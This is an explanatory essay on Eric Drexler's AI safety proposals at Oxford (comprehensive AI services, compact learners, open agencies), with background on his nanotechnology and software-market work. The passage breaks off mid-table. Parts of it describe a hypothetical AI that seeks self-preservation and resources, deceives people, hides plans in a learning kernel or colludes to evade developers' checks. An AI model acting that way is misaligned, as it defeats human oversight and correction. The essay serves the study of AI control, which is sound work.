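# Eric Drexler's work on AI at Oxford: comprehensive AI services, quasilinguistic neural representations and open agencies

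## Background: Drexler, the Future of Humanity Institute and the single-agent picture of AI

K. Eric Drexler (born 1955) is an American engineer who became known in the 1980s for his work on molecular nanotechnology, which would use machines to build things with atomic precision. Between 2015 and 2023 he published proposals about very capable artificial intelligence (AI), most of them at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford. They all claim that AI could match and then far exceed human ability at nearly every task without anyone building a single artificial agent that has its own goals and acts on the world to achieve them.

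This put Drexler at odds with much of the field, including the director of his own institute. Many writers on AI risk saw the single agent as the main danger, and often also as the main hope if someone could give it the right goals. If Drexler is right, much of the danger comes from one design among many, and developers can choose another. He could be wrong because a large collection of limited AI systems might behave like an agent, or because developers might build agents anyway since they are useful.

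### Drexler at Oxford

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, with three years of initial funding from James Martin, the benefactor of what is now the Oxford Martin School. It brought together philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists to study large questions about humanity's future. Sandberg, one of its longest-serving researchers, writes in the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that AI became central to the institute's work almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. The chapter on AI grew into a book of its own, *Superintelligence* (2014).

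Drexler came to Oxford while Bostrom was writing it. The Oxford Martin School's *Exploring a timeless landscape* (2011) announces Drexler's inaugural lecture, on nanotechnology, for 10 November 2011 and gives his title as Academic Visitor at the Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which Bostrom directed. Drexler still had that title in October 2014, when a researcher interviewed him about nanotechnology for Coefficient Giving's *Eric Drexler, Academic Visitor, Oxford Martin Programme* (2014). Sandberg says that Drexler joined FHI in 2011, which is consistent with this because Sandberg counts the Programme among FHI's projects. Drexler later became a Senior Research Fellow at FHI.

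His main documents on AI, with the affiliation that each one carries, are these:

- April 2015: Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed compact learning systems stripped of knowledge about the world. (MDL stands for minimum description length, a measure of compactness.) Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford University.
- 2019: Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed comprehensive AI services, a model of general intelligence as a growing pool of services. Future of Humanity Institute, University of Oxford.
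- 2021: *QNRs* (2021) is a technical report on quasilinguistic neural representations, a medium in which machines could record and share knowledge. Drexler (2021), in *Language for Intelligent Machines*, gave a short prospectus for the same idea on 21 September. Future of Humanity Institute, University of Oxford.
- 2023: Drexler set out the open agency model, which divides planning, criticism and action among separate AI roles, in a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Centre for the Governance of AI, University of Oxford.

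The last affiliation is slightly odd because the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began as a team inside FHI but, according to Sandberg, left the university in 2021 to escape the Faculty of Philosophy's restrictions. Drexler's AI work can therefore be accurately called an FHI programme only up to 2021.

By then FHI was in decline. The faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Its closing statement cites growing administrative headwinds within the faculty, while Sandberg more bluntly describes suffocation by bureaucracy. Both accounts come from the institute's side.

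The 2019 report is the longest and best known of the documents. Drexler wrote it as a series of Google Docs, shared between December 2016 and November 2018, largely in response to discussions among AI safety researchers. It therefore consists of forty loosely connected chapters, and Drexler acknowledges in the preface that he made only a modest effort to harmonise their terminology. Grants from the European Research Council and the Alexander Tamas Programme on AI Safety supported the work, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity, paid for the typesetting. In the acknowledgements, he thanks many of the people whose picture of AI he was criticising, including Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, as well as audiences at the AI companies DeepMind and OpenAI.

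Drexler's *About the Author* gives his current post as Senior Research Fellow at RAND Europe, a policy research institute, where he works on the geopolitical implications of AI. He also advises GovAI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, and Forethought's *Eric Drexler* lists him as a research affiliate. He still writes about AI in a newsletter, *AI Prospects*. His essays from early 2025 include "AI Safety Without Trusting AI" and "Large Knowledge Models", which are closely related to his Oxford work, and a piece arguing against staking the future on winning an AI arms race.

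### The self-improving agent

The single-agent picture of AI that Drexler opposed developed in stages. In the mid-1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at all intellectual work would also be better than any human at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, so long as they could keep it under control. His argument assumes that the machine is very good at design, but assumes nothing about its goals. It also leaves open whether the machine improves itself or a separate system.

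Bostrom's *Superintelligence* gave what later became the standard account of both points. In its central scenario, one AI system passes the human level and improves itself quickly enough to leave its rivals behind. It plans and acts in the world to achieve some final goal as fully as possible. If that goal differs even slightly from what people want, they may not find out until the system is too powerful to correct.

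In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses its actions based on the results it expects from them. The usual mathematical idealisation gives the agent a utility function *u*, which assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. If an action leads to outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its expected utility is p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ). An agent that maximises utility takes the action with the highest expected utility.

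The justification for describing a rational agent like this comes from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. They considered preferences among gambles and imposed four conditions:

1. Of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Preferences do not run in circles: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
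4. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.

Von Neumann–Morgenstern rationality means having preferences that meet all four conditions. For any such preferences, there is a utility function whose expected value gives the same ranking, and this function is unique except for its zero point and scale.

For example, suppose a win at chess has the value 1 and a loss has the value 0. If a player is indifferent between a certain draw and a gamble with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of losing, then a draw has the value 0.6. An even chance of a win or a draw is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so a consistent player must prefer it to a gamble with a 70% chance of winning and a 30% chance of losing, which is worth 0.7.

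The theorem does not require the outcomes to be large. The chess player's outcomes end with the game. The risk scenario adds the assumption that the agent has preferences about the future state of the whole world. Drexler stresses that economists and others developed the model as an idealisation of human decision makers, and that writers on AI later applied it to machines.

Two further theses explain why such an agent could be dangerous. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a more capable agent won't necessarily have better values. His instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, keeping their final goals unchanged and acquiring resources, because these help with almost any final goal.

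Drexler came across the second idea long before it had a name. In a historical note to his 2015 report, he dates his concern with AI risk to about 1977 and recalls a conversation from around 1990 with Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky remarked that for an infant, learning language is a subgoal of getting a drink of water. In the same way, a machine trying to play perfect chess might adopt the subgoal of converting the resources of the universe into computers. The final goal is harmless, but pursuing it without limit is dangerous. A machine whose task ended with the game would have no such use for those resources.

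*Superintelligence* discusses alternatives to the free-acting agent. One is the oracle, a system that only answers questions, which Bostrom had already examined with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg in a 2012 paper. Another is the tool, ordinary software without goals of its own. Bostrom doubted that tools would stay that way, because a program that searches hard enough for solutions might also search for better ways to run the search, and one of those could be to obtain more computers. Drexler therefore has to show how useful and very capable systems could avoid turning into agents, rather than just point out that AI systems need not look like agents.

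In 2015 Drexler described the single-agent picture as a sequence in which open-ended, unguided self-improvement produces a superintelligent system, which gains broad knowledge of the world, develops explicit long-range goals, makes plans of global scope and finds effective means to carry them out. In 2023 he described it as a single agent that holds its goals and plans internally, where the plans may be impossible for people to read, and also acts on them. Humans then face a powerful and possibly deceptive opponent. He added that safety proposals within this picture also tend to call for a dominant agent, an aligned one strong enough to suppress every unaligned competitor in the world.

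These accounts are brief, and defenders of the picture might object to some of the wording, but they show which parts of it Drexler meant to change. His 2015 proposal withholds broad knowledge from the AI. The 2019 report moves self-improvement out of the agent and into ordinary research and development. Open agencies separate goals, plans and actions, and the work on representations aims to put knowledge into a form that people can inspect.

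### The systems Drexler had in view

Drexler thought the agent picture was largely a product of its time. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a London talk that shares its title with the 2019 report, Drexler (2018) argued that people who discussed advanced AI early on had only rudimentary machines to go on, so they extrapolated from ideas about human thinking. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide by someone who has followed his AI writing for more than a decade, calls a deep rejection of anthropomorphism a cornerstone of his view.

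By the mid-2010s there were better examples, most of them neural networks. A neural network is a program built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds the products and passes a result to the next layer. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. Drexler noted in 2015 that such a system can have a surprisingly compact specification yet contain megabytes of opaque numbers after training.

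Neural networks represent words, images and other items as embeddings, which are lists of numbers chosen so that similar items have similar lists. The list for "boat" should be closer to the list for "ship" than to the list for "tax". Drexler pointed to a Google translation system that seemed to represent the meaning of a sentence in a form that belonged to neither language. Such a system may draw on very wide knowledge, but its task ends once it has turned one text into another. Drexler saw little to gain from modelling it as an agent with a utility function over future states of the world.

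Even if all of that is true of translation, it may not apply to running a company or a research programme, where the work takes a long time and the steps depend on one another.

### Forecast, design and safety

Drexler's documents contain claims of different kinds, often in the same paragraph, and evidence for one kind may do little for another.

Some of Drexler's claims are forecasts about what people will build. The 2019 report ends with one he calls robust: whatever becomes of advanced agents, we should expect increasingly general services at a superintelligent level to come before them. These services would perform their tasks far better than any human. What companies have built is evidence for or against such a forecast.

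Other claims are design claims, which concern what engineers can build. One is that a pool of AI services could include a service that develops new services. A working system would support this claim, and a credible way to build one from known components would support it less strongly. The claim could be true even if a forecast that developers will build such a system turns out to be wrong, since they may be able to build it but decide it is not worth building.

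A safety claim compares a design with its alternatives. The design must be feasible and must remove a hazard without creating an equal one elsewhere. Drexler writes in the preface to the 2019 report that the services view makes it relatively tractable to deal with what AI systems might choose to do, but also draws attention to how humans might choose to use them.

Drexler makes a coarser distinction, between the descriptive and prescriptive aspects of the services model. Design claims do not fit well under either, and they are easily confused with forecasts and safety claims. Drexler opens the introduction to the 2019 report by asserting that "responsible development" of AI can provide comprehensive services and thereby avoid the risks of self-modifying agents. The first part of this assertion is a design claim and the second is a safety claim. Neither is a forecast, because neither gives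 a reason to expect that development will be responsible.

The same distinction helps in reading favourable verdicts. Sandberg credits Drexler with showing that in many situations there is little need for a goal-directed agent, and judges that the 2019 report anticipated many later developments. Sandberg is a sympathetic long-time colleague who had urged Drexler to write up the talk behind the 2015 report. Even so, on safety he writes only that an economy of AI services may bring the benefits of superintelligence without "some of the risks" of agents.

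## From molecular machines to AI services: the engineering ideas Drexler carried over

Almost forty years before the 2019 report, Drexler was making design claims about machines that nobody could yet build. His work on nanotechnology gave him a method for arguing about future technology and an early picture of AI as an engineering tool. A collaboration in computer science added a model of software as a market of services. He also took from engineering in general the habit of describing a system by what its parts do for one another.

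It is harder to establish how far Drexler consciously carried these ideas into his work on AI, and most of the links are inferences from resemblance. On his website, alongside a description of his recent policy research, he says in general terms that his systems-level approach to technological change builds on his molecular engineering, starting with a 1981 paper, and that his current work applies the same methods. The reference list of the 2019 report includes none of his books on nanotechnology or papers on software markets. The omission proves little, because Drexler admits in the preface that he made little effort to assign scholarly credit and that familiar ideas very likely have uncited antecedents.

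### Exploratory engineering

Exploratory engineering is the study of machines that known physical laws allow but existing tools cannot make. It aims to show that at least one design would work.

Rocketry provides an early example. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the equation v = u ln(M/m) for the speed v that a rocket gains, where u is the speed of the exhaust, M is the starting mass and m is the mass left after the propellant has burned. A low orbit requires about 7.8 kilometres per second, and the exhaust of a hydrogen-burning rocket leaves at about 4.4 kilometres per second. M/m must then be at least e^(7.8/4.4), or about 5.9, so propellant must make up at least 83% of the starting mass, and more once gravity and air resistance are included. That is difficult but not absurd, especially if the rocket drops its empty tanks on the way. Nobody in 1903 could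 have built such a rocket, or worked out from the equation that the first satellite would reach orbit in 1957.

*Molecular engineering* (Drexler, 1981) applied this style of reasoning to chemistry. Cells make proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into definite shapes and serve as the working parts of natural molecular machines. Drexler proposed that people design new proteins, build molecular machinery from them, and use that machinery to gain general control over the structure of matter. Nobody could yet predict how a natural protein would fold, but Drexler argued that design was an easier problem. A designer can ignore every sequence that is hard to predict and choose one that folds reliably, while a biologist has to explain whatever sequence nature supplies. In a 1988 note, Drexler pointed to substantial progress in protein design compared with structure prediction. Later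 events also favoured his argument when, in 2003, David Baker's group made a protein with a fold unknown in nature, seventeen years before DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 could predict most natural folds accurately.

*Engines of Creation* (1986) presented the argument to the general public. Its central machine was the assembler, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* compares to an industrial robot. The assembler would hold reactive molecules in position and so control when and where each reaction took place. Ribosomes in living cells already build molecules to instructions when they make proteins. *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of Drexler's doctoral research, replaced the popular description with calculations of thermal vibration, friction, error rates and energy use.

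Wide safety margins make such calculations useful. If a bearing would still work with ten times the estimated friction, the designer does not need to know the friction exactly. Marvin Minsky made a related point about argument in his foreword, reprinted in the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006). He compared long-range prediction to a tall, slender tower of reasoning, and recommended supporting each important step in several ways before taking the next.

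The method separates the question of whether a technology is possible from the question of when it will arrive. In Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, a chapter of their 1991 book, Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit wrote that people could have conceived and analysed molecular nanotechnology with the science of forty years earlier, though they could not have built it. An analyst in 1950 could therefore have correctly judged the machines feasible without knowing when to expect them.

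The last chapter of the 2019 report, on whether affordable hardware could match the human brain, has much the same character. Drexler does not try to count the brain's operations. He compares two fractions:

- A neural network that classified ten images a second needed about 10¹⁰ operations per second. That is 10⁻⁵ of the capacity of a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, which cost about $150,000 in 2017.
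- The visual cortex takes up more than a tenth of the brain. If the equivalent task occupies about 1% of it, the task uses 10⁻³ of the brain.

Dividing the second fraction by the first gives 10⁻³ / 10⁻⁵ = 100, so by this measure the machine has a hundred times the brain's capacity. Similar estimates give ratios of 1,000 for speech recognition and 100 for translation. The brain fractions are rough guesses, but the conclusion for images would reverse only if the task took less than one part in 100,000 of the brain's capacity.

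Other methods give very different answers. Drexler notes that a 2008 study by Sandberg and Bostrom implies ratios between 1 and 10⁻⁷, depending on how closely the machine has to imitate real neurons. He avoids the extra computation this imitation requires by asking what it takes to do the brain's work rather than copy its mechanism. He concludes that affordable machines could perform human-level tasks at superhuman speed "given suitable software", but, as with the rocket equation, he gives no date. The margins are also less certain than in *Nanosystems* because they rest on personal judgement about the brain, whereas *Nanosystems* could use established physics.

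### AI that does engineering

In "Thinking Machines", a chapter of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler divides AI by purpose. Technical AI deals with the physical world and leads towards automated engineering and scientific research. Social AI deals with human minds and leads towards machines that could pass Alan Turing's test by conversing so well that a judge takes them for people. Drexler expected technical AI to matter more for the pace of technology. He also thought it might be easier to build, because a machine that passes for human must have knowledge and intelligence and also imitate the human forms of both.

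His main example was EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that searched for good designs by applying and revising rules of thumb. With Lenat's help, it designed a fleet that won a war-game tournament. It did this without conversing like a person or having interests outside the task. Drexler imagined an automated engineer that would work in much the same way, turning a broad specification into a detailed design with little human help.

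In the 2019 report, Drexler again separates useful intelligence from human likeness. Bostrom had urged readers to think of human minds as a tiny cluster in a vast space of possible minds, and Drexler replies that minds of every kind are a tiny cluster in a larger space of intelligent systems. He would count a coordinated pool of AI resources as general, high-level AI if together they could do theoretical physics, converse about AI tasks, and design cars, spacecraft and further AI systems. He also sees little reason to make a system for aerospace design develop AI as well.

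The continuity with 1986 is clear, although Drexler does not cite his earlier book for it. His guess about which kind of AI would be easier has held up less well. Training large language models on human writing taught them both to converse like people and to write programs, so developers reached automated engineering through imitation. Drexler could accept this and still keep his distinction, since he allows in 2019 that human-like learning may be essential to general intelligence and argues that human-like skills need not bring human-like goals. But a reader of "Thinking Machines" would not have expected engineering AI to arrive in systems that can also imitate people.

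### A market inside the computer

In *Markets and Computation*, Miller and Drexler (1988) proposed that large software systems should run as markets. Mark S. Miller was then at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, and Drexler was at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. They called such systems agoric, from *agora*, the Greek word for a meeting and market place.

Programmers had already learned to divide large programs into objects, which are self-contained pieces of software that hold their own data and communicate by sending messages. An object can be a few lines of code or an entire database. Miller and Drexler compared this protection of data to property rights and wanted to extend it to memory and processor time. Their design isolates objects in three respects:

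- **Information.** No object can read or alter the contents of another.
- **Access.** An object can send messages to another only if it has a reference to it. It can get that reference from its own creator, from a message by an object that already has it, or by creating the other object itself.
- **Resources.** Each object has its own memory and processor time, which it can use or transfer, and it bears the cost of its own activity.

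Resources need protection too. A round-robin scheduler, a common way to share a processor, gives every running process an equal turn. If Alice and Bob each run one process, each gets half the processor's time. If Bob starts three more, Alice's share falls to a fifth without her consent. In an agoric system, Bob would have to buy the extra time.

Miller and Drexler stress that security depends on what a system makes impossible. Programmers cannot secure an insecure system by running a secure language on top of it, because any program in the lower layer can bypass the language's rules and tamper with programs written in it.

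The owner of a machine charges the objects that run on it. Each object passes its costs on to whatever it serves and may add a royalty for its author, so the final user pays for everything. If that user also owns the machine, the money just circulates, but the charges still provide information about costs. The companion paper *Incentive Engineering* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) proposed auctions for processor time and decentralised negotiation for storage.

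Miller and Drexler describe a small exchange in words, which the table illustrates with invented figures. Two computers are for hire for an hour, and the faster one has special hardware for numerical work. One task is to prove a theorem and the other is to simulate fluid flow. The table shows the most each task could pay for each computer, in tokens.

| Task | Faster computer | Slower computer |
|---|---|---|
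| Theorem proving | 10 | 8 |
| Fluid simulation | 9 | 1 |

If theorem proving has the higher priority, a scheduler that goes by priority gives it the faster computer, for a combined value of 10 + 1 = 11. Now suppose the faster computer costs 6 tokens and the slower one costs 1. Theorem proving would have 10 − 6 = 4 tokens left on the faster computer and 8 − 1 = 7 on the slower, so it runs on the slower. The simulation would have 9 − 6 = 3 left on the faster computer and 1 − 1 = 0 on the slower, so it runs on the faster. The combined value rises to 8 + 9 = 17. Any price difference between 2 and 8 tokens leads to the same result, and no central scheduler needs the information that fluid simulation benefits from special hardware.

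The simulation's 9 tokens come from its customer, who pays 10 for the finished run. Of those 10, 1 goes in royalties to the author of an equation-solving object, 6 go to the owner of the computer, and 3 are left for the simulation.

Prices can also guide smaller decisions. A program should store a result when storing it costs less than recomputing it for all the requests expected over the same period. If it expects five requests an hour and each computation costs half a token, storage is worth up to 2.5 tokens an hour.

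Miller and Drexler did not expect every interaction between software objects to have a price. They drew on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist because using markets is costly. Advertising, bargaining and accounting can cost more than a small transaction is worth. Miller and Drexler therefore expected small objects to join into the software equivalent of firms, which would direct their own objects centrally and trade with others.

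In the main paper, Miller and Drexler also conclude that the idea of intelligence can be separated from individuality, consciousness and will. In the other companion paper, *Comparative Ecology* (1988), they imagine posing problems, with rewards, through a window in a box. A box containing algae and fish solves a few problems, one containing a person solves many more, and one containing an industrial civilisation solves more still. By this test a society is highly intelligent, even though its members have different goals and the society as a whole typically has none.

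This is probably the closest precursor to comprehensive AI services. In the 2019 report, Drexler describes services that have clients and employ narrower services, and he calls the general ability to develop new services a pool of functionality rather than a thing or an agent. He thanks Miller in the acknowledgements along with dozens of others, but doesn't say why, so the connection is an inference.

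If Drexler did draw on the market papers, he left prices and currency out of the passages that define and organise services. His attitude to evolution also changed. In 1988 he and Miller hoped that competition would produce orderly systems beyond anyone's ability to plan or understand. By 2019 he favoured stable products that developers test before release, and he warned that evolutionary pressure can turn simpler systems into powerful agents. The earlier hope would conflict with a safety proposal, since a system that nobody understands is hard to oversee.

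### Functions and interfaces

In *Radical Abundance* (2013), his later book on nanotechnology for general readers, Drexler contrasts scientific inquiry with engineering design. Scientists study physical things to arrive at a general theory, and if several theories conflict, at most one can be right. Engineers start with an abstract purpose and work towards a physical product, and they benefit from having several designs that would work. To design a large system, they first decide what it must do, then divide that function among parts and define each part's interface, meaning what it must provide to the others. The team responsible for a part can build it in any way that respects the interface.

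Miller and Drexler made the same division in their market papers. They use the example of a lookup table, which returns the entry stored under a given key. A programmer can build one as an array, a linked list or several other structures, and another programmer can write a program that uses the table without knowing which. The interface specifies what the table does, but not its speed or memory use. Miller and Drexler wanted prices to serve as a second interface that covers both.

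In section I.5 of the 2019 report, Drexler turns this into a way of thinking about AI. He starts with a desired behaviour and asks how to implement it, whereas an analyst usually starts with a complex system and asks how it will behave. Asking for "general intelligence" then means asking for a range of functions, which many different arrangements of parts might provide. In section 3.7, Drexler does state a source for the idea, and it is software engineering rather than molecular machinery. Software designers have defined architectures by functions and interfaces for decades.

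He adds that these principles "can and will" scale to superintelligent-level services. Software's past success is better evidence that they can scale than that they will. Even the claim that they can scale needs care when the components are trained rather than written. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper which Drexler lists in his references, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google warned that machine learning erodes the boundaries between software components. A trained model mixes its inputs, so a change to one can alter how the model uses all the others. An engineer can still put an interface around such a model, but it is much harder to specify everything the model may do behind it.

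### The dispute with Richard Smalley

The best-known challenge to Drexler's method came from Richard Smalley of Rice University, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering cage-shaped carbon molecules. In *Scientific American* in 2001, Smalley made two objections to assemblers. He argued that a machine would have to control many neighbouring atoms at once to control a reaction, and that its manipulators would not all fit because they too consist of atoms. He called this the problem of fat fingers. He also argued that the fingers would be sticky, since an atom might bind to the manipulator and not come off.

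Drexler responded in open letters, and *Chemical & Engineering News* published an exchange between him and Smalley on 1 December 2003. Drexler wrote that his proposal had no such fingers. It would bring reactive molecules together, as enzymes and ribosomes do, without gripping each atom separately. Smalley replied that enzymes need water, which rules out many materials an engineer would want, and that a machine working without water needs a different chemistry, which Drexler had not supplied. Drexler answered that machinery would carry and position the molecules, so no liquid was necessary. Smalley was not convinced, because pushing two molecules together does not ensure that they react in the intended way.

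Three years later, Drexler wrote that Smalley had refuted only absurd ideas from the popular press. Drexler had a good case about the fingers. But Smalley had fairly asked which reactions would work outside water, and a complete answer would have required experiments as well as calculations. Drexler also welcomed a 2006 review by the US National Research Council that examined the analysis in *Nanosystems*, though its findings were well short of an endorsement. By his own account, the committee found that quantities such as error rates and speed "can be calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence", and called for experiments.

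Part of the confusion came from a change of design. *Engines of Creation* had described assemblers that could copy themselves, and popular culture turned them into swarms that devour the world. Drexler writes that further study showed self-copying machines to be needlessly complex and inefficient, so in *Nanosystems* he analysed desktop-scale factories instead. In the 2019 report, he similarly replaces an AI that improves itself with a development process in which stable systems build other stable systems, and he lists self-modification among the assumptions that people borrow from biology. In both cases, a factory replaces something like an organism. The first change may have influenced the second, but this too is an inference.

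The change of design also shows why Drexler and Smalley had trouble settling anything. Drexler needed only one workable design, so he could respond to an objection to one assembler by proposing a different one, while Smalley would have had to rule out every design. A critic might reasonably complain that this makes Drexler's claim hard to refute. The remedy is to ask its defender for one design detailed enough that others can check every step, and for experiments on the doubtful steps.

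### From feasibility to forecast

Even if Drexler was entirely right about the chemistry, people might not build the machines. The probability that a technology will exist by a given date is the product of at least three probabilities: that it is possible, that someone finds a route to it in time if it is possible, and that someone pays to complete the work if there is a route. If these are, for example, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the product is 0.09. Proving that the technology is possible would raise the first probability to 1, but the product only to 0.1.

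Drexler and his co-authors acknowledged this in Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, another chapter of their 1991 book, where they call the path and timetable of nanotechnology unpredictable because these depend on what people choose to do with their time and resources. His own forecasts were less cautious. In a discussion of *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, one participant cites a comparison of thirty-year forecasts that seven futurists made in 1995, in which Drexler came last. He had expected that by 2026 there would be complete assemblers, revived cryonics patients, uploaded minds and a substantial part of the economy outside the solar system. None of this has happened. In the anniversary letter of 2006, Drexler describes what a nanofactory could do and, within a page, suggests that such abilities may arrive sooner than most people would expect, but twenty years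 later nobody has built a nanofactory.

He did better at predicting information technology, but not uniformly. The same participant credits *Engines of Creation* with foreseeing a global hypertext system. The World Wide Web arrived, but Drexler complained in 2006 that it lacked the feature he considered crucial. He wanted an easy way for readers of a controversial document to see its best-rated criticisms, and building one required no new physics.

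Agoric computing had a similar fate. Miller and Drexler found no obstacle to building it, and suggested that nobody had done so because small systems did not justify the overhead and programmers had felt no urgent need. Companies now sell access to software and AI models that run on the companies' own machines, much as Miller and Drexler proposed for an engineering service. But within ordinary computers, a central scheduler still allocates processor time without any bidding.

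The 2019 report anchors its forecast in current trends as well as feasibility. In 2006, by contrast, Drexler had attributed the lasting appeal of *Engines of Creation* partly to its reliance on physics and broad principles instead of current trends. By 2019, companies were already selling AI services and automating parts of AI research, so he could start from an existing industry. That is a considerable advantage over assemblers, and it supports the expectation that services would spread. It gives less support to his further claim that the incentives to build risky, self-transforming agents appear "remarkably small", because that claim depends on what developers and their customers will want. Even a complete working system of AI services would not establish it.

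## Limiting what an AI component knows and can do

In his first report on AI at Oxford, in April 2015, Drexler assumed a much worse starting point than a growing industry of AI services. He supposed that AI systems could already improve AI systems rapidly, that nobody understood what went on inside them, that economic pressure would ensure their use anyway, and that nobody knew how to control a superintelligent agent. He proposed giving the untrusted system only one job, building the smallest possible system that can learn. Developers would then control what the small system learned.

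### Learning and competence

The proposal only makes sense if the ability to learn can exist without much knowledge. In chapter 2 of the 2019 report, Drexler points out that people call a child intelligent for learning quickly, but call an expert intelligent for what the expert can already do. In his view, Good and Bostrom hid this difference by defining superhuman intelligence in terms of competence. An expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems, so even in people competence does not strictly require further learning.

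Software developers routinely separate learning from use. A company trains a network, freezes its weights and releases it. Thousands of copies can then work without changing, while the company pools their experience to train the next version. A competent system that has stopped learning stays as its developers tested it. A system that can learn but has no knowledge of the world has little to act on.

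Even when a large language model's weights are fixed, the model can learn a fact or a method from the text of a request and use it for the rest of the conversation. Freezing the weights therefore prevents lasting changes, but not all learning.

### Minimum description length

Minimum description length, the "MDL" in the title of the 2015 report, is a principle from statistics. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, starts from the observation that any regularity in data makes a shorter description possible. Given data D, the simplest version of the principle is to choose the model M that minimises

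L(M) + L(D|M),

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and L(D|M) is the number needed to describe the data with the model's help.

Suppose the data are 10,000 binary digits, of which 2,000 are ones, in no apparent order. If a model assigns a digit the probability p, an efficient code uses −log₂ p bits for it. With a model that assigns ones a probability of 20%, the code uses 0.32 bits for each zero and 2.32 bits for each one, or about 7,219 bits in all. Encoding the number of ones takes another 14 bits.

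| Model | L(M) | L(D\|M) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Coin with 20% ones | 14 | 7,219 | 7,233 |
| Complete copy of the digits | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

The copy fits the data perfectly but saves no space, because the model itself contains all the digits. The principle favours the biased coin because it captures the only regularity in the data.

Grünwald also notes that the same model can have a long description in one code and a short one in another, so L(M) is somewhat arbitrary until someone fixes the code. Drexler left the choice of code open in 2015, but he suggested describing a learner in a high-level programming language with a library of ready-made algorithms, so that each algorithm would add only its index number to the description. This is practical, but the description length then barely counts the library's contents. If the library included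 a trained language model, adding a few bits to the description would give the learner everything the model had absorbed, so developers would have to vet the library as carefully as the learner.

The counting is harder for neural networks because one must first round every weight to some precision. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, avoid describing the weights. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob the labels for a set of images they both have. They agree in advance on a network, its starting weights and a training procedure. Alice sends a first batch of labels, both train the network on it, and the network's predictions then let her send the next batch in fewer bits. By the end Bob can reconstruct the trained network, although Alice never sent him any weights. A short recipe and a body of data have produced a large network, which is the separation Drexler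 relied on.

The method also gives a rough measure of how much the network learned. Alice uses more bits than she would have if Bob had started with the finished network. Yang and colleagues prove that, on average, this excess is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights when the network fits its training labels almost perfectly. The excess measures only the amount learned, so a thousand bits about chess count the same as a thousand bits about poisons.

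### How compactness is meant to remove knowledge

Drexler changed the textbook rule. His compact learner is the shortest system that can pass a broad set of tests after suitable lessons, and it does not have to describe any data. The lessons do not count towards its length, so building in anything they can supply makes the system longer than it needs to be.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a learner needs 1 million bits for its learning methods and also contains a vocabulary of 50,000 words at 100 bits each, which adds 5 million bits. A language course could teach the vocabulary later. Leaving it out shrinks the learner from 6 million bits to 1 million, and the learner still passes every test.

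The learner could not recover the vocabulary by thinking, because words are accidents of history and logic does not determine whether the missing dictionary was Chinese, English or Klingon. Drexler said much the same about most of biology, and about chemistry that depends on quantities such as the mass of the electron. He expected the remaining knowledge to be in formal sciences such as mathematics, logic and computer science. Detailed plans for acting in the world would disappear too, because they have to specify people, places and mechanisms, and those details take up space without helping the learner to learn.

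An untrusted system might try to hide a plan inside a structure that the tests require. Drexler replied that a capable process would build new, compact structures to do the same work, so people could discard a needlessly complicated one without understanding it. This is less reassuring if the untrusted system does the rebuilding.

Drexler dealt with that problem more fully in chapter 30 of the 2019 report. He describes how developers could go back to a version stored before the trouble began, rerun development with different data and objectives, and have diverse systems compete to produce the smallest "learning kernel". A kernel with a hidden plan would be longer than an equally good one without it, and would lose. The score also includes some of the computing needed to expand the kernel into working systems, since otherwise the shortest program might take far too long to run.

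The competition works only if at least one competitor submits a clean kernel, which depends on the systems not colluding. It also needs a clean version to go back to. Drexler assumed in 2015 that the ability to improve AI would appear before dangerous agency, or that developers could make it appear first by repeating the work along another path. If the two appeared together, rerunning development could recreate the original problem.

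### Controls from the outside

Most of this reasoning treats the AI system as a black box. In chapter 9 of the 2019 report, Drexler accepts that the internal workings of neural networks may stay unintelligible, but argues that developers can still learn a great deal from a system's inputs and outputs. If a system never receives some piece of information, in training or in use, it can produce that information only by inference. The same is true of groups of components, because a component cannot pass on information it lacks, even in a code that no human can read.

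The 2019 report lists six external controls, five of them adapted from 2015:

| Control | What developers do | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
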